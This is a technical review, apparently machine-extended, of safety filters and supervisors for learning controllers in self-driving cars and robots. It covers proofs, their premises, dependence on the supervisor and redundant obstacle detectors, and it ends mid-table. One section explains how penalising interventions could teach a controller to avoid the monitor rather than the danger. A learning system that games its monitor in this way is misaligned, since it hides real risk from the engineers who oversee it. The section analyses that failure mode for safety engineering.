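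Evans and colleagues first compared this method with conventional training on four simulated tracks. The conventional controllers could crash, and their rewards depended on progress, completed laps and collisions. They trained for 40,000 steps and the supervised controllers for 6,000. These totals overstate the difference somewhat, since rewards levelled off after about 20,000 steps for the conventional controllers and 4,000 for the supervised ones. In tests without the supervisor, the supervised controllers had shorter lap times and higher completion rates on every track. On the scaled Monaco circuit, they completed 95% of laps, compared with 70% for the conventional controllers.

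A controller was then trained on the real car, starting from random parameters. The car drove two laps at 2 metres per second (about 800 steps), stopping every 20 steps to update the controller's parameters. Training took around ten minutes and caused no crashes. Interventions were already much rarer after about 400 steps.

The final test, run without the supervisor, compared this controller with one trained for 30,000 steps in a simulator. Both completed laps on the training track and, at 1.5 metres per second, on a smaller track that was new to them.

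| Measure on the real car | Training track, simulator-trained | Training track, trained on the car | New track, simulator-trained | New track, trained on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| Distance driven | 65.7 m | 61.6 m | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |
| Mean steering angle | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad | 0.31 rad | 0.09 rad |

This is good evidence that a small car can learn to steer under supervision without crashing. It is weaker evidence that supervision caused the better driving, because the two controllers also had different rewards. The simulator-trained controller's reward increased with progress along the track, while the other's depended only on avoiding interventions.

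That reward would also be a problem in a car that controls its own speed, because the car could avoid every penalty by standing still. The small car's parameters never changed while it was moving, so the study didn't test a controller that updates in the middle of a bend.

### When a filter costs no performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter need not limit how good a controller can become. Such a limit is a common worry because filters stop the controller from trying some commands. A perfect filter always outputs a safe command and never changes a command that is already safe. A command is "safe" here if it keeps the system in the largest recoverable set that any backup could achieve.

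With such a filter, the theorem guarantees three things:

- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
- If the learning algorithm would converge on ordinary problems of this kind, it also converges with the filter in place.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible return under the filter, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

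The last claim follows from comparing two calculations of the best value in a state s. Let φ(s, a) be the filter's output for the proposal a, and let V(s′) be the value of the next state. Then

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)].

The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe commands. The best values must satisfy this equation in every state, and since γ is below 1, only one set of values does. The best return under the filter therefore equals the best return achievable with only safe commands.

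For example, suppose that accelerating near the lorry would be worth 10 but is unsafe, coasting is safe and worth 6, and braking is safe and worth 4. A perfect filter replaces acceleration with a safe command, but the learner can still get 6 by proposing to coast. If the filter also forbids coasting, because it assumes a wet road when the road is dry, the learner can get only 4. The loss comes from forbidding safe commands, so a filter that is permissive enough causes no loss in the long run.

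The assumptions exclude much of real driving. They require a perfect filter, which nobody has for a car in traffic. They also require the physics, the rewards and the filter to stay the same over time. This rules out a backup that relearns its model on a new surface, as well as worn tyres and ice unless the state includes them. These exclusions are a problem for online learning, because changing conditions are a main reason for wanting it.

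The theorem also doesn't address how long learning takes, and its convergence claim helps only if the learning algorithm already has a convergence guarantee, which algorithms that train large neural networks usually lack.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, using a small wheeled robot called Car. One task was to reach a goal without hitting pillars or leaving a walled area, and the other was to circle quickly without crossing a wall. They used learned approximations of a perfect filter and ran each method with five random seeds.

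One filter used model predictive shielding with a learned backup and had no violations in either task. Another used a network's estimate of whether the state was safe and had some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both filters matched or exceeded unfiltered SAC's final return. With shielding, the robot also learned the circling task faster and ended with a clearly higher return.

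The zero-violation count covers only the main policy's training, which took 100,000 or 150,000 steps depending on the task. The backup had already trained for two million steps in the simulator, where crashes do no damage. A car would need its filter before it began learning on the road.

The theorem also requires the same filter in training and in use, and experiments support this. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), a simulated drone trained without a filter or penalties scored 222 out of 250 when tested without a filter and 200 with one. Drones trained with the filter scored up to 214 when tested with it. *FAITH* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance on the circling task when the policy hadn't trained through its filter.

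### Smooth composition instead of a switch

The theorem concerns the end of learning, but Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that abrupt interventions can stop learning before then. When the backup takes over completely, the executed command no longer depends on the policy, so the policy learns little from that step about how to avoid the next intervention. The sudden change also makes it harder for the critic to estimate value, because similar proposals on either side of the trigger have quite different results.

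Their design, AutoSafe, makes blending part of the policy. The backup's weight λ rises from 0 at the centre of the safety envelope, where V = 0, to 1 at its edge, where V = 1:

λ = (e^(pV) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

The parameter p controls how late the backup gains influence. At V = 0.5, λ is 0.38 when p is 1, but only 0.007 when p is 10. The network learns p along with its other parameters, within fixed limits.

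The learner stores the executed command, which is now its own policy's output, so the record no longer pairs one controller's command with the result of another's. When the network's command changes slightly, the executed command changes by 1 − λ times as much, so the policy keeps getting useful updates during mild interventions. Exploration noise shrinks by the same factor. At the edge, where λ = 1, the network's influence and the noise both fall to zero, and AutoSafe works like an ordinary switch.

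Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with six other safe-learning methods and plain SAC on four simulated tasks. The table shows AutoSafe's results beside those of a Simplex switch, each averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | Return, AutoSafe | Return, switch | Violations, AutoSafe | Violations, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
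| Quadrotor | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |

AutoSafe kept a large lead on the quadrotor at every trigger setting that let the learner fly. The difference on the four-legged robot means little, because its returns varied by several hundred between seeds. That difference also depends on the trigger. The table's results for both robots used V = 0.5, but at V = 0.25 the switch scored 1,970 on the four-legged robot and AutoSafe scored 1,479, with no violations by either.

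The switch had 50 violations, even though its certified backup should have prevented them all. The certificate came from a simplified linear model, so it may not have held for how the simulated quadrotor moved. If so, AutoSafe stayed safe partly because it avoided states the backup couldn't handle.

A further cart-pole test suggests that switching causes trouble when the backup's goal conflicts with the task. The backup always moved the cart towards position 0, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. With a switch and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, interventions became rarer at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, as the critic's errors rose sharply. AutoSafe kept reducing its use of the backup. A car might have the same conflict if its backup always steered towards the lane centre while the learning controller steered away from it to give a cyclist more room.

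Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a real cart-pole while the controller was still learning. A Raspberry Pi computed commands 50 times a second, and a separate workstation periodically sent it new parameters. Over three runs, performance improved and λ fell. They did not run a switch on the same hardware for comparison.

Other studies suggest that abruptness alone is unlikely to explain the stalled learning. The filters in Safety Gymnasium also replaced commands outright, and the robot learned well. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing an unsafe command worked better on average than moving it to the nearest safe one. Hamilton and colleagues likewise got the most consistent results from a Simplex switch, perhaps because it intervenes late and leaves the learner more varied experience. A backup that keeps working against the task seems a more likely cause, and designers could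 reduce that conflict by giving the backup a better goal.

### Relying on the supervisor

A controller that trains under supervision may never learn to stay safe by itself, and the optimality theorem allows this. If the filter turns acceleration into coasting near the lorry, proposing either action has the same value, 6, so training does not discourage the controller from proposing acceleration. Training has this effect when it records the proposed command without a penalty.

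In drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed how much the penalty matters. They penalised the squared size of each correction and tried four penalty weights. All the controllers had stopped learning before the test.

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The penalty weight that gave the best supervised flying produced a drone that could hardly do the task without the filter. A weight of 10 removed this dependence but lowered performance by about 3 points. The largest weight lowered it by 12 points, although in theory even a large penalty need not lower the best return, because a controller can avoid it by proposing the command the filter would have chosen. Whatever the weight, every controller broke some limits once the filter was off.

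Dependence on supervision also varies by chance. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, some PPO controllers in the same group became dependent and others didn't, although they differed only in random seed. In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, the controllers succeeded in 92% of supervised tests but only 34% of unsupervised ones. With a penalty, the figures were 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional task, the penalised controllers did equally well with or without supervision.

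Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't regard a controller's dependence on the filter as a problem if the filter always stays on. For a car this is only partly reassuring, because a dependent controller needs the supervisor to work nearly all the time. The same supervisor defect is therefore much more dangerous than it would be with an independent controller, which needs the supervisor only occasionally.

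### Switching the supervisor off

Engineers can test for dependence in a simulator or on a closed track where leaving the lane does no harm:

1. Freeze the learning controller's parameters.
2. Choose a range of starting states, including some close to the limits.
3. Drive from each one with the supervisor on, then again with it off.
4. Compare how often the car completes its task, how often it breaks a limit and how close it comes to doing so.

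Success rates alone can hide a controller's dependence on its supervisor. In another version of the docking task, controllers trained without a penalty succeeded in 85% of tests with the supervisor and 83% without it, but when unsupervised they broke a speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. Controllers trained with a penalty succeeded slightly more often and broke a limit on fewer than 1 step in 500.

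If the car keeps learning after it passes the test, it may come to depend on the supervisor, so engineers would have to retest newer versions of the controller. A car that fails may still be safe under supervision, since the drones that performed worst without their filter had no violations with it.

### Why fewer interventions can be misleading

Most of these studies treat a falling intervention rate as a sign of learning, but the rate depends on the monitor as well as the controller. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations in a month, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Some months later, the log shows only 45 interventions in a month. The log alone doesn't show whether the controller has improved and now gets into 50 dangerous situations, of which the monitor misses 5, or still gets into 100, of which the monitor misses 55.

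Penalties can make the second case more likely, because they reward the controller for avoiding interventions, whether or not it avoids danger. For example, the monitor may misjudge the lane edge on a road with worn markings and fail to intervene when the car drives too close to the kerb. A controller penalised for interventions elsewhere on the road could learn to drive near the kerb.

In AutoSafe, the learner adjusts p, which is part of its own supervision. If p rises from 1 to 10, the backup's share, λ, falls from 38% to under 1% at V = 0.5, although the machine is no safer. In the cart-pole tests, p rose as the task diverged further from the backup's goal. AutoSafe limits the danger by always switching to the backup at the edge of the envelope, but a falling λ is poor evidence of safer behaviour unless V falls too.

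An easier route or better weather would also reduce interventions, so engineers need to compare similar drives. They need a measure of danger independent of the monitor, too, such as the distance to the lane edge measured by a separate sensor. If interventions halve but that sensor records as many near departures from the lane as before, the monitor is probably missing faults.

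## Checking what a safety guarantee covers

A falling number of interventions is weak evidence of safety, so some designers offer a proof instead. A phrase such as "assured safety" or "lifetime safety" summarises a theorem that covers particular limits under particular conditions. To judge the claim, engineers need to check what kind of guarantee the theorem gives, what it assumes, and whether those assumptions hold on the road.

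### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose a car centred in its lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. An invariance guarantee means that if the car starts within 1 metre of the centre, it stays within 1 metre. A stability guarantee bounds the car's offset from the centre, e(t), and the bound usually shrinks with time, for example |e(t)| ≤ 3|e(0)|exp(−t). Under this bound, a car that starts 0.5 metres off centre may swing out to almost 1.5 metres before it settles, so a stable car can still leave its lane.

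A probabilistic guarantee that covers 99.9% of ten-minute drives still allows a 39% chance of at least one violation over 500 independent drives. Oh and colleagues warn about a weaker kind of guarantee, common in reinforcement learning, that limits only the average severity of violations. An average lane departure of 1 centimetre per trip could mean 1 centimetre on every trip, or 10 metres on one trip in a thousand and none on the rest.

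### Why the proof can ignore the learner

The usual argument for supervision is an induction. Let R be the recoverable set, which lies inside the safe set.

1. The car starts in R.
2. If the car is in R at some step, the supervisor predicts where the proposed command would lead. It lets the command through only if the next state is also in R.
3. Otherwise the backup controller acts. By the definition of R, it has a command that keeps the car in R.
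4. The next state is therefore in R in either case, and the argument repeats for every later step.

This argument does not use the learning controller's parameters, so the safety theorem of Oh and colleagues and the lifetime safety guarantee of Cao and colleagues hold whatever the learner does. Changes to the road or the vehicle can still invalidate them.

### The premises and what breaks them

The induction relies on at least six premises about the rest of the system.

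| Premise | Why the proof needs it | Driving event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate is correct | The supervisor must test the car's real position | In low sun, the camera follows a tar seam instead of the lane line |
| Model mismatch stays within its bound | The predicted states must include the real one | The front wheels reach black ice in a bend |
| The actuators are strong enough | The backup must be able to carry out its command | The brakes overheat on a long descent |
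| Computation finishes on time | The command must suit the current state | The computer overheats in a traffic jam and slows down |
| The safe set is correct | Staying inside it must prevent harm | Roadworks narrow the lane, but the stored limits stay the same |
| The backup's equations have a solution | There must be a command to apply | The car enters a tight bend too fast for any permitted steering angle |

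Designers can allow for small errors by making the safe region smaller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin to the barrier condition that grows with the largest expected model error. For example, if a car's brakes can be commanded to slow it at 6 metres per second squared but the real deceleration may be 1 less, the designer must calculate the stopping distance with 5. At 20 metres per second, this raises the distance from 33 to 40 metres. If the designer added the margin but kept the 33-metre boundary, the filter would command braking at 7 there, which the car can't deliver.

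A margin does not help if the error has no known bound, as when the camera follows the wrong line. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem as correct reasoning about an incorrect model of the world. They also point out that using thresholds set from tests in a proven monitor does not turn them into formal guarantees.

The assumptions behind a safety guarantee can also fail together. Freezing rain blurs the camera, reduces grip and weakens braking, so engineers can't treat these failures as independent and multiply their probabilities.

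Experience with a real car suggests that the premises of a safety guarantee are hard to maintain while a controller adapts. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a full-size race car that kept adapting its learned model on a single track. The car could still violate its safety envelope during adaptation, and early runs could fail when there was too little data from the real car.

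### The conditions in Real-DRL's theorem

Mao and colleagues give their conditions as inequalities, so engineers can check them with a calculator. Their theorem concerns the real-time patch, the backup that computes a new feedback gain when it takes over. It guarantees that the backup keeps the state inside the safe set, respects the actuators' limits and brings the state back inside the trigger boundary. The conditions use these quantities:

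| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| η | Trigger boundary, as a fraction of each safety limit | 0.6 |
| χ | Backup's goal, as a fraction of the state at the trigger | 0.3 |
| θ | Reach of the patch around the goal, as a fraction of each limit | 0.5 |
| α | Factor by which the squared error V must shrink per step, before the mismatch allowance | 0.8 |
| φ | Setting that trades tolerance of mismatch against demands on the backup | 1 |
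| κ | Largest permitted mismatch, measured as hᵀPh | To be found |

Here h is the difference between the real and predicted next states, and V = eᵀPe measures the deviation e from the backup's goal. The edge of the ellipsoid inside the patch is where V = 1.

The geometric condition is η < θ + χη < 1. With a lane limit of 1 metre, the backup takes over at 0.6 metres from the centre (η) and aims to return to 0.18 metres (χη). The patch extends 0.5 metres (θ) from that goal, to 0.68 metres, so it contains the starting point and ends inside the lane limit.

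The condition on mismatch comes from following V for one step. The real next deviation is the predicted one plus h. Squaring this sum produces a term that contains both, and a standard inequality splits it into two separate parts. The result is

V⁺ < αV + (1 + φ)κ/φ.

With the example values, V⁺ < 0.8V + 2κ. After many steps, V can settle no higher than 2κ/0.2, or 10κ. V must fall below (1 − χ)²η²/θ², which is 0.7056, to guarantee that the car is back inside the trigger boundary. The mismatch bound κ must therefore be below about 0.07.

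Because V is a squared distance, the permitted error is the square root of κ, about 0.27. In a single step, the car may deviate from its predicted state by at most 27% of the distance from the goal to the ellipsoid's edge. If the ellipsoid reaches 0.5 metres sideways and 0.1 radians in heading, this permits an error of about 13 centimetres or 0.027 radians, but not both at once. The solver calculates a new P for each patch, so an error that is acceptable in one patch may be too large in another.

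This tolerance requires a strong backup. With φ = 1, the model's predicted V must fall by at least 60% at every step. Mao and colleagues chose φ = 0.01 and α = 0.9 for their cart-pole, which lowers the required fall to about 11% but also lowers the permitted error to about 3% of the distance to the edge.

### Checking the published settings

Mao and colleagues report that all their settings meet these conditions. The cart-pole's settings do, but the values they list for the robots do not. For the real four-legged robot, they list η = 0.6, χ = 0.3 and θ = 0.3. With these values, the patch reaches only 0.48 of each limit, but the backup takes over at 0.6, which is outside its patch. Elsewhere they give η as 0.3 for the same robot. That value satisfies the geometric condition but not the mismatch condition, whose left side is 0.77 and must be below 0.49. The simulated robot's settings also put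 the starting state outside the patch.

The backup's matrix inequalities must also have a solution, and one of them appears to contain a mistake. It requires the ellipsoid to be large enough for the trigger state measured from the centre of the safe set, but the proof needs room only for the deviation from the backup's goal. In the lane example, the ellipsoid can reach at most 0.5 metres and the trigger state is 0.6 metres from the centre, so the inequalities have no solution. Measuring from the goal would reduce the 0.6 metres to 0.42 and remove the conflict. The cart-pole settings have the same conflict. Since the experiments ran, the software probably used something different from the printed inequality, in which case the printed theorem does not describe exactly what ran.

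The proof also assumes that the backup takes over exactly at the trigger boundary, but the car can move past the boundary between steps. At 30 metres per second with a heading error of 0.12 radians, it drifts 18 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. It could go from 0.59 metres, just inside the boundary, to 0.77. The new goal would be at 0.23 metres, which is 0.54 metres away and beyond the patch's reach of 0.5. The car would still be in its lane, but the theorem would not apply. A designer could fix this by triggering earlier or by checking each proposed command, as in the induction.

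### What a loss of grip does

The earlier one-variable example shows how ice affects the bound. The deviation follows x⁺ = 1.1x + bu, with b = 1 on a dry road, and the backup uses u = −0.6x. If the edge of the patch is at x = 1, the dry-road model predicts a next deviation of 0.5 from there. When a change in grip changes b, the actual next deviation differs from that prediction by 0.6(1 − b).

The square of this mismatch stays below 0.07 as long as b is above about 0.56, so the guarantee still holds if the steering loses up to about 44% of its effect. On ice, with b = 0.1, the mismatch is 0.54 and its square is 0.29, about four times the limit, and the deviation grows.

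Between these cases, the car can recover even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. If b is 0.3, the mismatch is too large for the theorem to apply, but the deviation still shrinks by 8% per step. It stops shrinking only when b falls to about 0.17. When a premise fails, the proof no longer applies, and the car may or may not still be safe. The forest runs by Cai and colleagues, in which robots using Real-DRL fell, show that a system can fail in this situation.

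### Measuring the mismatch while driving

Mao and colleagues recognise that their bound may fail in conditions such as snow squalls. They respond with the correction described earlier, which uses an estimate of h from the last prediction and measurement. If hᵀPh exceeds κ, the backup adds a command a_c such that Ba_c ≈ −h, where the matrix B describes how the model responds to commands.

The published formula lacks the minus sign. If a crosswind pushed the car to the right, the formula as published would steer it further right. The omission is probably another mistake in the write-up, since the formula's stated purpose is to cancel the error.

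Even with the right sign, the method assumes that the mismatch in the next step will be about the same as in the last one, which Mao and colleagues justify by the short time between measurements. The assumption is reasonable for a steady crosswind or a slowly weakening motor. But at 30 metres per second and twenty steps a second, a car crosses a 1.5-metre patch of ice in one step. The backup then measures the mismatch on the ice and applies the correction on the dry road beyond it, which introduces an error.

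The actuators must also be able to cancel the mismatch. In a simple lane-keeping model, steering changes the heading in the current step and the lateral position only in the next. If a gust moves the car 5 centimetres sideways without turning it, the formula gives a correction of zero.

The model's B also has to be roughly right. In the ice example, the backup calculates its correction as if b were still 1, so the correction has only a tenth of the intended effect. A larger command might compensate, but the theorem's check on actuator limits covers only the original feedback command, without the correction.

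The method relies on the measured state. If the camera switches to the wrong lane line, the measured position jumps by perhaps half a metre. The backup treats the jump as mismatch and steers against a disturbance that never happened. Compensating for mismatch may well help in practice, but the theorem's proof does not include it, so it can't restore the guarantee after the bound has failed.

### Guarantees with a stated probability

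If nobody knows a firm bound on the mismatch, engineers can estimate one from data. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution of errors:

1. Drive n test trips and record the largest model error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a permitted failure rate of 5%, take the error at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.

If the largest error is recorded on each of 99 trips, the largest error on the next trip will be no greater than the 95th smallest of those values with a probability of at least 95%. A finite bound with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded requires at least 999 trips.

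The calculation assumes that the next trip comes from the same conditions as the test trips. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons this assumption can fail. Online learning is another reason, because each update to the controller changes where the car goes and what errors its model makes there.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a small example in which a safe system becomes unsafe this way. The model predicts that a command u changes the state x at the rate u, but the real rate is −(1 + x)u, so the system moves in the opposite direction. The state must stay at or above zero. During calibration, u is always negative, so the real state increases and stays safe. Engineers then use the measured errors to set a margin for a safety filter.

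With a calibration command of −0.1, a one-second trip and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the margin is about 0.31. Suppose x is 0.1 and the filter's γ is 1. The filter requires a command of at least 0.21 to push the state away from zero, but the real state falls at 0.23 per second and crosses zero in less than half a second. Every calibration run was safe, and the margin was correct for the controller used in calibration, but the model error under the new command is 0.44, which exceeds the margin.

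Other road users can cause the same problem by reacting to the car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous shift, because a change in the controller causes it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) describe a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not cross in front of an accelerating one. They keep the driving policy fixed for an episode, collect data, and calibrate a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path. Before changing the policy, they increase the radius by the maximum amount the change could shift the pedestrian's path.

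For example, if the calibrated radius is 1.2 metres and the planned change could move the pedestrian by 0.2 metres, the next policy must leave 1.4 metres. The method needs a safe initial policy and a known limit on how strongly people react to the car. By the paper's formula, a 5% failure rate with 99% confidence in the calibration requires more than 921 runs per episode, which a controller that updates every second could never collect between updates. The case studies were a quadcopter and a car with a pedestrian.

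*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits policy updates by using data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. A learner can calculate exactly how the new policy would change the probability of each command, even when the effects of those commands are unknown. This method suits learning better than a bound that assumes a fixed controller, but it requires policies whose command probabilities can be calculated, and it may need recalibration when driving conditions change.

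Engineers can also certify the learning controller and its filter together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for calculating the probability of safety from independent test runs. By that formula, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The starting states in the tests must match those in use, and the certificate covers only the controller and filter that were tested together. The induction argument is not limited to one such pair, but it requires a correct bound on mismatch, a requirement the statistical methods try to avoid.

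### Safety without progress

Many of these theorems hold even for a car that never moves. If it is parked in the centre of its lane, its lateral and heading errors are zero. A supervisor that rejects every command will keep it there, and the induction still holds. For the small wheeled robot used by Oh and colleagues, the backup's plan ends with the robot standing still, which is explicitly the safe state.

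The safety limits for the real robot in *Real-DRL* also allowed it to stand still. Mao and colleagues commanded a speed of 0.35 metres per second and permitted an error of 0.6. A robot standing still at the right height has an error of 0.35, and one walking backwards at 0.2 metres per second is still within the limits. Their robot walked forwards because of its reward and training, not because of the safety theorem. The theorem does require the backup to return the state to the region where the learning controller drives, which is a small form of progress. But the learning controller may leave that region at the next step, and the two could alternate for ever.

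Designers need a separate claim about progress, such as the share of trips the car completes within a set time. In Tsai and Hariri's simulation, a supervisor for driving safety alone did not keep the car on its mission. They reached the same conclusion in a small test where a trained highway-driving network with fixed parameters supplied the commands. Adding progress to the supervisor's limits shrinks the recoverable set, because the backup must then preserve a way to finish the trip as well as a way to stop. On a blocked road there may be no way to finish, so the designer has to decide in advance which requirement the car gives up.

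## Protecting the supervisor against its own faults

Every safety proof for a supervised car assumes that the supervisor works. But the supervisor can also fail, which is most dangerous when the learning controller fails at the same time. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen use the term common-cause failure for several failures with one shared cause, and warn that such failures can defeat redundancy.

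A single fault can affect both the learning controller and the supervisor. Low sun could dazzle a camera they share, or a processor that runs both could overheat. If engineers use the same model of the car to train the controller and to calculate the supervisor's limits, an overestimate of grip in that model would affect both. The supervisor can also fail on its own, by finishing a calculation too late or by taking over from a controller that was driving well.

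### How a shared cause limits redundancy

Suppose the learning controller and the supervisor each fail in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). If instead 5% of each component's failures have a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 200,000 hours (10,000/0.05), or about 500 times as often.

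Shared causes now account for almost all joint failures. Making each channel's own faults ten times rarer would hardly change the total, but making shared causes half as frequent would nearly halve it. A third channel wouldn't help if the same causes disabled it too.

The 5% is only an illustration, but other industries have tried to measure the real share. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems* uses failures reported in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, where the shares were higher than in many existing data sources.

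A hidden fault in the supervisor can do as much damage as a fault it shares with the learning controller. The supervisor seldom has to act, so nobody may notice that it has stopped working. If engineers test it only every 1,000 hours, it will be broken about 5% of the time. The learning controller would then fail while the supervisor was broken about once in 200,000 hours, even if their faults were independent.

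These rates are far from the industry's targets. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, aims for one accident per billion hours from sensing mistakes and hardware or software failures. Proving this by driving would take more than a billion hours, so the paper relies on pairs of sensors whose errors are completely uncorrelated. It also raises the objection that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

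*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results in which neural networks could not be assumed to make independent errors, even with different sources of data. The results don't apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and lidar.

### A second obstacle detector

A supervisor can't brake for an obstacle it doesn't detect. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or a combination. Calibration faults are hard to detect because every sensor can seem healthy. If vibration turns a lidar by 1 degree, for example, an obstacle 50 metres ahead appears 0.87 metres to one side, possibly outside the car's path. Combining several sensors may hide such a fault without revealing which sensor has it.

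Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the system had not detected a lorry or a roadside barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. Bansal and colleagues therefore put a second detector beside the learned one. It uses Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that involves no learning:

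1. A lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. For each direction, take the measured points from the lowest beam upwards and calculate the slope between neighbouring points.
2. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, treat that point and those above it as part of an obstacle.
3. Compare the obstacles with the learned detector's list.
4. If one is missing from the list and could collide with the car before the car can stop, brake.

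Engineers can prove which obstacles this algorithm will detect. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface. The slope is 0 on the road, some angle α at the first point on the obstacle, and 90 degrees at the second. The two changes, α and 90 − α, add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues use arguments like this to show that the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

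The proof is possible partly because the task is limited. To avoid a collision, the supervisor has to determine how near an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, but not whether it is a van or a cow. Overestimating the distance is dangerous, so that error needs a strict limit, while underestimating it only makes the car overcautious.

The bound also determines how fast the car can safely drive. If D is the available stopping distance, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, the top speed is

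v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the published figures imply that it was certain to detect the back of a saloon car only within about 21 metres. With braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the top speed from which a car could stop within that distance is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour.

This figure is slightly optimistic. It allows 0.01 seconds for computing, but Bansal and colleagues measured up to 0.038 seconds for the detector and 0.010 seconds for the fault check. With those delays, the limit is about 17.4 metres per second. Allowing another 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond lowers it to about 15.4.

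### What Perception Simplex can and can't catch

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings of real driving from the robotaxi company Waymo. The recordings contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic check found that the detector had covered 7,402 of them. Manual inspection showed that the other 163 were either inaccurately labelled or had been detected but split into pieces, so the detector had missed none. However, the same vehicle can appear in many frames, so the sample is less varied than the count suggests.

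They then ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo as the main driving system, without online learning. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle ahead from Apollo's list of objects. The outcomes matched those of braking fully from the start at speeds below 17.71 metres per second, but there were more collisions above that speed.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it depends on the weather. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze reduces lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The safe speed would be about 12 metres per second with a range of 10 metres. If the range fell to 1 metre, the lowest beam wouldn't reach the road, so the proof would no longer apply. Fog would also obscure the view of the learned detector's cameras, making it a common cause of failure for the detector and the supervisor.

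The design also doesn't correct bad decisions. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the learned detector misses it, the supervisor brakes. Once the detector finds the deer, the supervisor stops braking, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and their supervisor can't compare the two. A car with a faulty learning controller would therefore need a separate check on the controller's commands.

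### How learned and verified detectors can cooperate

Perception Simplex often brakes needlessly because its detector has no lane information, so it may treat a vehicle parked beside the lane as a hazard. *Synergistic Simplex* reduces this braking by letting the learned system and the supervisor exchange information.

The supervisor can send the learned system the position of an obstacle it has missed and request a new plan. It checks the new plan the same way as the first and brakes if that plan also fails, so a bad plan can't weaken the guarantee.

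Using information from the learned system requires more care, because the supervisor then relies on something unverified. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the supervisor use only learned outputs that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. This allows lane detection but excludes a learned program that cleans up sensor data before obstacle detection, because one fault in that program could hide an obstacle from both detectors. The paper also excludes outputs that depend on the learned obstacle detector, because using them would create a loop.

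When the supervisor has lane information, it brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the throttle for obstacles in a neighbouring lane and ignores the rest.

The theorem guarantees safety if the learned obstacle detector fails while the lane detector works. Neither Perception Simplex nor Synergistic Simplex guarantees safety if both detectors fail, but Synergistic Simplex is worse in that case because its supervisor uses lane information. Suppose a wrong lane estimate leads to an unsafe plan half the time, an uncaught missed obstacle does so 80% of the time, and a wrong lane estimate also misleads the supervisor half the time. If both detectors fail, the chance of an unsafe plan is then 90% without a supervisor, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with Synergistic Simplex.

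The paper accepts this extra risk because a car with a faulty lane detector is already in danger. But the paper's definition of independence allows the two learned outputs to have a common source. In the experiments, both came from TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, and used the same camera and lidar data. If such a network kept learning on the road, one bad update could damage both outputs at once and put the car in a situation the theorem doesn't cover.

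The main experiments used the CARLA simulator, with no online learning. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system drove past each obstacle ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
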